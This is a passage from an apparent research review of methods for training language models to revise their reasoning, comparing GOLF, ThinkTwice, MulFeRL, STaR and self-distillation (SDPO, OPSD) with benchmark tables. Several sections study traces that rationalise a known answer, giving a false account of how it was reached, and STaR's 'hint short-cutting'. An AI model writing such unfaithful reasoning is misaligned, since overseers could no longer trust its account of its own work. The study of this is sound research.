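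Inserting a revision every time did worse than using no revisions. Huang and colleagues suggest that constant guidance dilutes its own benefit. The mismatch may also be responsible, since the revisions were written from a different prompt. Such a revision is worth using despite the mismatch when the group has no other signal, but most groups with a success already have a signal.

Training also made the model better at revising. On RefineBench, which grades revisions against a checklist, the GOLF model passed 57.07% of cases when it was given the checklist and 28.41% when it wasn't. The GRPO model passed 42.80% with the checklist and 24.25% without it.

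### Training revision without saying what is wrong

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen et al., 2026) avoids the mismatch by training each revision only with the prompt that produced it. The model first makes eight attempts at a problem and learns from them through ordinary GRPO. One attempt, picked at random, then goes into a second prompt with a fixed instruction to check each calculation, explain any mistakes, and explain the solution more clearly if it is already correct. The model writes eight revisions and learns from them in the same way.

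The reward is always 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The instruction is the same whether the attempt was right or wrong, and the model gets no outside critique, so it has to judge for itself whether the attempt was right.

These are pass@4 scores (at least one of four answers correct) for Qwen3-4B. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including 90 AIME problems. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

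| Training | AIME, first attempt | AIME, after one revision | Average, first attempt | Average, after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.18% | 45.25% | 56.01% | 64.10% |
| GRPO | 39.06% | 48.91% | 62.22% | 67.42% |
| DAPO | 42.54% | 49.86% | 64.53% | 69.01% |
| ThinkTwice | 44.11% | 60.43% | 65.57% | 71.88% |

ThinkTwice improved first attempts as well as revisions, even though it never trained the model to produce a revision from the question alone. Song and colleagues' result was different, perhaps because ThinkTwice's revisions draw only on the model's own work, which is also available during a first attempt. With OLMo3-7B, first attempts averaged 64.22% with ThinkTwice and 62.45% with GRPO, but ThinkTwice made no difference on AIME.

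By the second half of training, the ThinkTwice model also almost never made a correct solution wrong when revising it, while the GRPO model did so at more than five times the rate of ThinkTwice's best version. Over 300 training steps, ThinkTwice took only 3% longer than GRPO.

The benefit of revising is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the tests limited each response to 3,000 tokens. In one example, about the area of an octagon, the first attempt ran to 1,280 words without giving a final answer. The revision used the same approach and finished in 633 words. Some of the gain from revising may therefore come from the extra tokens, which would also help explain why the untrained model gained 16 points on AIME. The limit applied to every method, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

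In some of ThinkTwice's revisions, the model still sees the correct answer, because the randomly chosen attempt can be correct. This happens more often as the model improves, so revision shifts from correcting mistakes to rewriting sound solutions.

Jiao and colleagues illustrate both stages with a single problem, which is to find a simple formula for a long fraction of products. Early in training, the first attempt worked through n = 1, 2 and 3 and gave 85, which is correct only for n = 3. The revision derived the general formula, 8n² + 4n + 1, by cancelling each denominator with the previous numerator. Later in training, the first attempt reached the formula in 1,222 words, with repeated recalculations and numerical checks, and the revision presented the same argument in 358 words.

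The shorter version is easier to read and check, but it is a worse record of how the model reached the formula because it leaves out the recalculations. Both versions receive the same reward.

### Several rounds of verbal feedback

Li and colleagues' method, MulFeRL, uses feedback only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. GPT-4o reads the failures two at a time, comments on each pair and merges its comments into one note. The note identifies the first serious mistake, quotes a line or two of the faulty reasoning and lists steps for fixing it. GPT-4o is instructed not to reveal the answer or a full solution.

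The model then tries the problem again from the beginning. It receives the note but not the full failed attempts, which should limit contextual drag. The note appears at the start of the model's reasoning, in a space reserved for feedback. If all eight new attempts fail, GPT-4o writes another note and the model tries once more.

What happens next depends on the new group:

- If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model trains on the group with GRPO.
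- If all eight succeed, GRPO has no signal, so a different rule pairs each success with one of the previous failures and makes the success more likely relative to the failure.
- If all eight still fail after the second note, the model learns nothing from that problem.

MulFeRL keeps the note in both halves of the importance ratio, so the model trains on a response to the prompt that actually produced it. The three methods compare as follows:

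| | GOLF | ThinkTwice | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work in the prompt | All failed attempts | One random attempt, right or wrong | A note about eight failures |
| Outside help | Critiques, or the correct answer in mathematics | None | GPT-4o's advice |
| Revision trained as a response to | Its own prompt and, if inserted, the question alone | Its own prompt | Its own prompt |

MulFeRL avoids the mismatch, but this creates a gap between training and use, because GPT-4o provides no note at test time. The format narrows this gap by letting the model fill the reserved space with advice to itself or leave it empty.

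Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, MulFeRL raised the average score of Qwen3-4B to 68.36%, compared with 61.24% for GRPO and 63.65% for Critique-GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 46.26% with MulFeRL, 39.58% with GRPO and 42.83% with Critique-GRPO. Qwen3-4B scored 61.26% without the extra rounds and 65.96% without the rule for all-correct groups.

Much of the gain could come from GPT-4o's knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT-4o's outputs, spending about as much on GPT-4o as MulFeRL does. The model reached 66.22%, an improvement over GRPO 70% as large as MulFeRL's. MulFeRL still reached 65.62% when an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B wrote the notes, so the method benefits from a stronger critic but doesn't depend on one.

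### Final answers, judged quality and faithfulness

None of the three papers tested whether the revised traces were faithful. GOLF measured whether final answers were correct, whether programs passed their tests, how well responses followed instructions, and how GPT-4o judged their quality. ThinkTwice measured the correctness of final answers and the length and format of responses, and it includes a few worked examples. MulFeRL's main results count correct final answers in the required format.

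One of MulFeRL's experiments comes close to testing faithfulness, because it changes what the model reads before it reasons. Li and colleagues gave the trained Qwen3-4B one round of feedback at test time. Its average score was 72.05% with accurate feedback, 67.04% when the diagnosis was corrupted, and 66.19% when the feedback was based on a reversed verdict. The feedback affected the answers, but Li and colleagues didn't check whether the traces acknowledged that influence or whether the answers depended on the steps written in them.

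Higher accuracy can't show whether GOLF's revised traces are derivations or rationalisations either. An inserted revision needs only a correct final answer, so a trace that derived 33 and one that worked backward from it would both receive a reward of 1 and enter training with the same advantage, 0.875.

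## How a known answer turns a derivation into a justification

A model that already has the answer can pick steps because they lead to it, instead of searching for them. Developers originally supplied answers so that they could get training data from problems their models could not solve.

### STaR and the supplied answer

*STaR* works in rounds. The model attempts every training problem, and a program keeps the traces that reach the correct answer. For each problem the model fails, the program prompts it again with the correct answer marked, to get a trace that leads to that answer. The program then deletes the mark from the prompt and stores the trace as if the model had found the answer unaided. The model trains on all the stored traces before the next round.

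Without the second prompt, the loop stops improving the model, because the model trains only on problems it can solve and learns nothing from the rest. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own successful traces, and 72.5% when the training data also included explanations of supplied answers. On grade-school mathematics, the explanations added only 0.6 points.

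The developers also noticed a failure they called hint short-cutting. In one variant, training included some marked answers so that the model would keep the skill of explaining them. One question asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then gave the marked option, "train station", as its answer.

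Developers still build training data this way. A prompt in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gives a model a question and its correct answer and asks for a concise summary of the reasoning, which must begin with "Okay," so that it reads like a model starting to think. *TraceForge* offers some support for the practice, citing earlier work in which students learned more from traces reconstructed after the fact than from answers alone. But a developer who can check answers can usually keep sampling traces from a model that hasn't seen the answer instead.

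### Three routes into a revision

A model that revises its work can receive the answer in a critique, from a successful attempt, or from agreement among the other attempts.

A critique turns a derivation into a justification most directly when it states the answer, as in GOLF's mathematics training. Huang and colleagues took that format from Zhang and colleagues. Longer critiques can themselves be justifications. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), the critic receives the correct answer, restates it, judges the attempt, and then explains why the answer is right. The critic has to restate the answer because some critics kept their own wrong understanding even after seeing it. The reviser therefore reads the critic's argument for an answer the critic was given.

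A critic that has the correct answer may still not know where an attempt went wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave critics a wrong trace and a reference solution and asked them to quote the errors. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of the traces, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B, criticising its own traces, did so in 18% to 21%. A critique can therefore misidentify the error while giving the correct answer, and the reviser then has to invent a repair that reaches that answer.

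Such critiques help. Maniparambil and colleagues took 19 hard problems that Olmo-3-32B-Think had failed to solve in eight tries and had it continue from its incorrect reasoning traces. It succeeded 9.3% of the time with a critique and 4.3% with only a cue to correct its reasoning. The researchers state that this is not unaided self-correction, because the critic had access to the solution.

A successful attempt reveals both an answer and a way to reach it. Methods that merge random subsets of attempts often show the model a successful one, and *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) puts successful attempts in the prompt of a model that assesses another attempt from the same group. The easiest way for a model to use a successful attempt is to copy it. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), an agent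 doing simulated household tasks received a list of the actions that complete the task, and 71% to 89% of the actions it took appeared word for word in the list.

A reviser can copy another attempt without rationalising. If attempt 3 in the worked problem derived 33 and the reviser repeats its steps, the text still records a derivation, though the reviser did not carry it out. The worse case is a reviser that keeps its own flawed approach and adjusts a step until the result matches the known answer of 33.

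Agreement between attempts can give a model a target answer even if nobody has labelled one as correct. If four of five attempts end in 33, the model can treat 33 as the target and write reasoning that leads to it. *STaR* suggests using the majority answer in place of a known one so that the method can run on questions without known answers.

But the majority can be wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports on three models that each made 16 attempts at 150 questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 attempts 43% of the time. In those cases, a model that wrote towards the consensus would be defending a mistake even though the right answer was in its prompt. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) says that voting in this situation amplifies errors.

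Models don't always follow the majority of candidate answers. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model read the candidate answers with their reasons and wrote a final answer. When wrong candidates outnumbered the correct one, it gave the correct answer 22% to 41% of the time. The remaining cases don't show that it deferred to the majority, since the questions may have been hard.

### An experiment that varies only the prompt

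Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested what a supplied answer does to training data. The main version used Qwen3-8B both to write the traces and to learn from them:

1. The model wrote two traces for each mathematics problem from an ordinary prompt, and two more from a prompt that gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.
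2. A program discarded every trace with a wrong final answer.
3. Lee and colleagues kept the 935 problems that had a correct trace of both kinds, and used one of each per problem.
4. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces and another on the answer-visible ones, with the same settings.
5. Both copies then took the same tests, with no answers in their prompts.

The penalty is the accuracy of the copy trained on answer-blind traces minus the accuracy of the other copy. These are averages over three training runs:

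| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-visible traces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (contest problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder contest problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Across all three runs, the penalty was between 15.6 and 16.6 points on MATH-500 and between 26.7 and 28.3 points on the 60 AIME problems. Within MATH-500, the penalty was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the answer-blind traces therefore gave no measurable improvement, while training on the answer-visible traces made the model much worse, even though all of them had correct answers.

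The copy trained on answer-visible traces did worse partly because it sometimes failed to finish. In one run, it gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy. But it was also less accurate on problems that both copies finished, by 7.3 to 9.5 points across the three runs. It wrote about 29% more than the other copy in the test, even though it had trained on shorter traces.

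The answer-visible traces were typically about 5,800 characters shorter, which could have been the real cause of the penalty. Lee and colleagues therefore cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its partner, keeping the correct final answer, and trained another copy of the model on the cut traces. It scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the penalty. Cutting a trace presumably leaves gaps that make its argument less coherent, yet the cut traces were far better training material than complete arguments written towards a known answer.

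The penalty also appeared when other models wrote the traces. In single runs, Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points on MATH-500 with traces from a Nemotron model and 10.2 with traces from a GLM model. The penalty was less reliable when the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's traces. It was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points in three runs, an average of 6.9.

### Code and multiple-choice questions

For programming, the supplied answer was a complete reference solution, and a trace counted as correct if its program passed the tests. Over three runs, models trained on 379 answer-blind traces averaged a 68.3% pass rate on the MBPP+ benchmark, compared with 58.8% for models trained on the matching answer-visible traces. The gap ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across runs. On a second benchmark, HumanEval+, the answer-visible models averaged 9.2 points lower, but this difference is only 1.6 standard errors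 from zero.

Of the answer-visible traces, 92.1% repeated a fragment of the reference solution word for word, compared with 12.2% of the answer-blind traces, which could match it only by arriving at the same code. Answer-visible traces again did worse after a control for length. Over two runs, they gave 59.2%, compared with 70.7% for shortened answer-blind traces.

Answer-visible traces carried no detectable penalty on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the three-run averages were 37.6% with answer-blind traces and 40.2% with answer-visible ones. On a sample of 2,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the averages were 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that choosing an option needs little derivation. This is convincing for questions that test recall, but less so for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions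 need several steps of working.

The multiple-choice results may help to reconcile the experiment with *STaR*, whose clearest gain on ordinary questions came from a multiple-choice test. The mixture of data matters too, and explanations of supplied answers made up only about a tenth of the training examples in that test. When Lee and colleagues imitated the method with Qwen3-8B, adding traces for the failed problems brought the share of examples written with the answer visible to 45.8% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2% in a single run. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share was 27.6% and accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points over two runs.

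Weak models also have more to gain from any reasonable training. The same DeepSeek model scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training only on answer-visible traces and 89.7% after training only on answer-blind ones, with the two post-training scores averaged over three runs. A developer who tried only the answer-visible traces would have seen the score rise without learning that answer-blind traces raised it more.

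### Traces that state the answer early

Lee and colleagues looked for a sign in the traces that could explain the harm. Their measure is the answer-first rate:

answer-first rate = traces that state the final answer within the first fifth of the reasoning ÷ all traces

The figure was 26.6% when the model had not seen the answer and 47.4% when it had. In the median trace, the answer first appeared 59% of the way through if the model had not seen it and 30% if it had.

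The measure is weak evidence about any single trace. A trace will count as answer-first if the model solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the trace checking, or if it happens to use the same number as the answer for something else. In the worked problem, the backward revision mentions 33 only in its last line, so the measure would classify it as a derivation.

To find out whether the early statements matter, Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-visible traces into 438 that state the answer early and 497 that don't, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. Problems whose answers come up early might simply teach less, so they also trained copies on the answer-blind traces for the same two sets of problems. In a single run, the MATH-500 scores were:

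| Problems in the training set | Answer-blind traces | Answer-visible traces | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-visible trace states the answer early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 |
| Answer-visible trace states it later or never | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

The penalty was 21.2 points larger for the early set in this run and 16.9 points larger on average over three runs. The answer-blind copies did about equally well, so the problems themselves don't explain the difference. Most of the harm was therefore associated with the traces that state the answer early, though the other traces also did some harm.

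Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appears from each of the 438 early traces, removing about 1.4% of a typical trace. Training on the edited traces gave 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for the originals and 94.0% for the answer-blind versions. Deleting that line closed 83% of the gap, though the comparison uses the single-run figures above.

This result complicates Lee and colleagues' explanation. They describe the early statement as a symptom of a trace that reasons backwards from its answer. If it were only a symptom, deleting it should not help, because the edited traces were still written towards a known answer. It seems more likely that the statement itself causes much of the harm, by teaching the model to announce an answer before it has one. When the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the model then has to announce a guess and argue for it, or keep writing without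 settling on one. The figures for unfinished responses fit this account. In one run, the copy trained on the early traces gave no usable answer to 15.4% of the test problems, compared with 1.6% for the copy trained on the later ones.

The habit of stating the answer early also carried over into the model's own writing, though less clearly. In the first run, the copy trained on answer-visible traces stated its answer early in 48.7% of test responses, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy. The answer-visible copy did so more often in all three runs, and the gap remained when both copies were correct. But the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when "early" meant within a fixed number of characters, because the answer-visible copy wrote longer responses.

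The deleted line also shows why a loss of accuracy does not measure unfaithfulness. Deleting it did not change how the model had produced the traces, so if they were rationalised before, they still were afterwards, and a reader would have found this harder to recognise. Yet training on the edited traces produced a much better model. Lee and colleagues measured how useful the traces were for training, and a trace can be useful for training even if it gives a false account of where its answer came from.

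### Predicting the damage before training

The answer-first rate costs little to measure, because it needs only a sample of traces and the known answers. Lee and colleagues asked whether it could predict which models would suffer most. For eight models, they measured how far the rate rose when the answer was in the prompt, then trained each model on its own traces of both kinds. For four of the models, they made a prediction before they knew the outcome:

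| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Predicted penalty | Actual penalty on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | | 7.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | | 29.2 |

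The actual penalties for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are averages of three runs, and the other six are from single runs. Across only eight models, the correlation between the rise and the penalty is 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.99). All four predictions were somewhat too low.

Stronger models also tended to have larger penalties, which alone could have produced the pattern, but the correlation was still 0.91 after adjusting for initial accuracy. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had the largest rise, at 45.5 points. Lee and colleagues left it out because both of its trained copies scored below 5%, so the relationship is untested at that extreme. The largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters, so these results don't show how frontier models would behave.

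### The request matters more than the answer

The main experiment changed two things at once. The answer-visible prompt contained the answer, and it also asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction:

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
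| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "final-check" version | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction, "out-of-band" version | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the penalty came from the request to reach the answer. Telling the model to derive the solution first removed almost three-quarters of the penalty, and the answer-first rate fell from 47.4% to 36.0%. The penalty nearly disappeared with the neutral instructions, whose scores are averages of three runs. It may be slightly larger than it appears in the table, because Lee and colleagues trained the neutral versions with a memory-saving technique. An answer-blind copy trained the same way scored 96.2% in its only run, and measured against that score, the penalties for the two neutral versions would be about 2 points.

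A visible answer does much less damage to training when the prompt doesn't ask the model to aim for it. That doesn't necessarily mean the answer shaped the text less. Peng and colleagues found that instructions to conceal an answer can make a model's writing depend on it more.

### What follows for feedback from other attempts

The experiment applies most directly to critiques that state the answer, and for those critiques the wording of the revision prompt matters. GOLF's instruction not to work backwards is closer to the derive-first instruction than to a request to reach the answer, so a 16-point penalty would be a poor estimate for GOLF's traces. GOLF also uses reinforcement learning, whereas Lee and colleagues trained their models to imitate every trace.

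The choice of problems, however, could make the gentler instructions look much more effective than they would be in GOLF or *STaR*. A problem entered the experiment only if it had a correct answer-blind trace, so Qwen3-8B could already solve all 935 unaided and had a derivation to give when the prompt told it to derive the solution. GOLF and *STaR* supply answers for problems that the model has just failed, where it may have no derivation and working backwards may be the only way to comply. The imitation of *STaR* did include failed problems, but it did not vary the instruction.

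We can only infer that showing a model its own successful attempts does similar harm. The closest evidence is the programming experiment, which supplied a whole solution and still found a penalty of 9.5 points. But that solution was a reference program, not another attempt by the same model, and it came without the reasoning that produced it. A successful attempt with its trace gives the reviser steps to reuse, which might reduce the harm. Generative Self-Refinement also warns the model that any or all of the attempts may be wrong, which gives it a reason to check them, whereas a prompt that marks one attempt as correct gives it an answer to work towards.

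The inference is weaker still for agreement, because the model has to notice the shared answer itself and may not trust it. If it does write its reasoning to reach the consensus answer, the result could be worse than anything in the experiment, where Lee and colleagues discarded every trace with a wrong answer. A developer who substitutes the majority answer for a known one can't do this, and on the 150 questions in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, more than a fifth of the majority answers would have been wrong. A direct test would repeat the experiment with a successful attempt, or several attempts that agree, in place of the supplied answer, and would include problems that the model cannot solve without help.

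## Learning from a copy of the model that has seen a solution

With self-distillation, a copy of the model can be shown a successful attempt and used to re-score the model's failed attempt, and the model learns from those scores. The copy doesn't write a revision, so there is no new trace that could be a rationalisation. But because the copy has seen the solution, its scores may favour steps that make sense only to a reader who has seen it too.

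### How the copy scores an attempt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January 2026. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts from the question alone, and a program checks them.
2. For each attempt, the program builds a longer prompt for the copy. It contains the question and a successful attempt from the same group or, if there is none, the error messages that the failed attempt produced.
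3. The copy goes through the original attempt as if it were its own response to this prompt. At each position, it gives a probability for every possible next token, but it writes nothing new.
4. An update moves the model's probabilities, which depend on the question alone, towards the copy's.

The loss for one attempt is a sum over its positions:

loss = sum of KL(P_model(next token | question, earlier tokens) ‖ P_copy(next token | question, feedback, earlier tokens))

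KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. KL(p ‖ q) adds up p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible tokens and is zero when the distributions are identical. The update changes only the model and treats the copy's probabilities as fixed targets. The copy's weights follow the model's slowly, because training became unstable when the copy changed as fast as the model.

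Minimising this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which every possible token has its own advantage. This is the quantity A that Kara and Ersoy used to compare kinds of feedback, the log of the copy's probability for the token minus the log of the model's. In the worked problem, suppose the copy sees attempt 3 and re-scores attempt 2. After the words "Numbers on both lists are multiples of", the probabilities might be:

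| Next token | Model | Informed copy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4", which begins "4 × 6 = 24" | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| "12" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The advantage of "12" is log(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = log 3, or about 1.10, so training makes "12" more likely at this position even though attempt 2 never used it. This position adds about 0.37 to the loss. GRPO would give every token in attempt 2, including the two correct counts, the same negative advantage.

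SDPO also avoids the mismatch in GOLF, which trains a model on text it wrote in response to a different prompt. In SDPO, the model writes every token from the question alone, and the extra information affects only the scores.

On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues reached 39.9% accuracy with only error messages as feedback, 42.6% with only successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Accuracy fell to 44.5% when they also added the model's own failed attempt to the copy's prompt. When the copy wrote solutions from that prompt, 30.0% of the solutions produced the same output as the failed attempt, compared with 10.1% when the prompt didn't include it, which looks like contextual drag.

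Error messages let the model learn even when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine programming questions that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for adding past feedback to a growing prompt.

### Gains in science and programming

Across four sciences and a tool-calling test, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts.

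The science and tool-use results vary a lot by task. These are the best scores within five hours of training:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

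Chemistry accounts for about nine-tenths of SDPO's total lead in this table. The average lead across the other four tasks is only 0.4 points, and GRPO did better in biology with both models.

Hübotter and colleagues interpret the shorter responses as more efficient reasoning. They print excerpts from two answers to a multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model's answer was wrong and took 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and a remark that it was going in circles. The SDPO model reached the correct answer, 2.61, in 764 tokens. But the excerpt from its answer gives only general remarks about the molecule's polarity, then places the value between 2.0 and 3.0. It doesn't derive that range, which determines the answer because only one of the four options falls within it.

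### What happens to expressions of uncertainty

In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues reported in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that SDPO also shortened responses in mathematics, but that accuracy fell. They suspected that a copy that has seen the solution expresses little uncertainty, and that the model learns to write just as confidently without having the solution.

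They first measured how a visible solution changes what a model writes. They took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight tries, and counted occurrences of ten markers of uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| In the prompt besides the question | Correct | Tokens per response | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
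|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model wrote from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution, thinking included | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model could see the full solution, its responses contained 95% fewer markers. Most of the drop came from the responses being shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds.

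In the second row, which is the most relevant to rationalisation, the model saw a finished write-up of about 640 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 78%, so it clearly used what it saw. Yet it used hesitant words such as "wait" and "maybe" almost as often as a model working unaided, so these words are poor evidence that a model didn't have the answer.

Kim and colleagues then trained the same model to imitate 800 correct traces of each kind:

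| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Traces written without a solution | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Traces written with a full solution in view | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

All 1,600 traces reached the correct answer, but training on the second kind more than halved accuracy on both AIME contests. Those traces were only about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the first kind, so their length could have contributed to the drop as well as their lack of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the cause in their experiment, but their two kinds of trace were much closer in length.

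SDPO harmed the model less than imitation did, but the harm was still large. When the copy saw full solutions, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its starting value, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the thinking from the solutions reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

To test whether suppressing uncertainty causes the damage, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO to discourage the ten markers, without using a copy of the model or a solution. They set the advantage to −0.5 or lower wherever the model wrote a marker, even in a correct attempt. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as with SDPO but less severely. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the model can express doubt in words outside the list.

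This is good evidence that penalising such words can harm a model, but it doesn't show how much of SDPO's damage comes from this. The penalty also disrupts ordinary writing, since "check", "might" and "likely" have many uses. Penalising ten equally common words unrelated to uncertainty would help separate the two effects.

Self-distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes a study in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Attempts from such a model may be less useful for revision, because a group of them is less likely to include a correct one.

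### Why chemistry gained and mathematics lost

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how many kinds of problem the training covers and how closely the test resembles them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and 90% are used for training and the rest for testing. In programming, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back half of the test cases during training. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 varied problems and tested on different ones. A short, confident routine can work well on a familiar type of question, but a model facing a new type needs to notice when its first approach is failing.

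They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO even on the training problems. On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, however, SDPO lowered scores the most when the training set was smallest, and even the full set left the model worse than before training.

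The question format may also have helped in chemistry, because at least some of the questions are multiple-choice, and Lee and colleagues found no detectable penalty from answer-visible traces on multiple-choice tests. Varying the number of mathematics problems can't separate this explanation from the one about coverage.

### Whether the solution contributes anything

A series of audits from August 2026 onwards tested whether the hidden solution is responsible for the gains. Most examined on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which is closely related to SDPO. In OPSD, a frozen copy of the original model sees a worked solution supplied with the problem.

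The main complication is thinking mode, an optional setting that makes Qwen3 models write a long block of reasoning before they answer. OPSD often has the model write short attempts with this mode off, while the copy scores them with it on. The copy then differs from the model in two ways. It has the solution, and it predicts text as a model in thinking mode would.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (October 2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, each to learn from a copy of itself in thinking mode, and varied only whether the copy saw the solution. After 100 updates, they tested the models on five mathematics contests with thinking off. The models whose copy had seen only the question did better, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. Qiu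 and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage". The models were apparently learning to do with thinking off some of what they could already do with thinking on.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested the same three model sizes with thinking on. The models averaged 53.5% before training.

| Thinking mode of the model in training | Thinking mode of the copy | Copy sees the solution | Accuracy after training |
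|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Yes | 56.2% |
| Off | On | No | 55.4% |
| On | On | Yes | 50.7% |
| On | Off | Yes | 36.6% |

About 70% of the gain in the first row remained when the copy had no solution. Turning off only the copy's thinking lowered the score by 14 points, so the switch mattered far more than the solution. The method is appealing because it needs little compute. For Qwen3-1.7B, 50 steps of OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0% in mathematics, while 50 steps of GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, however, OPSD lowered the average.

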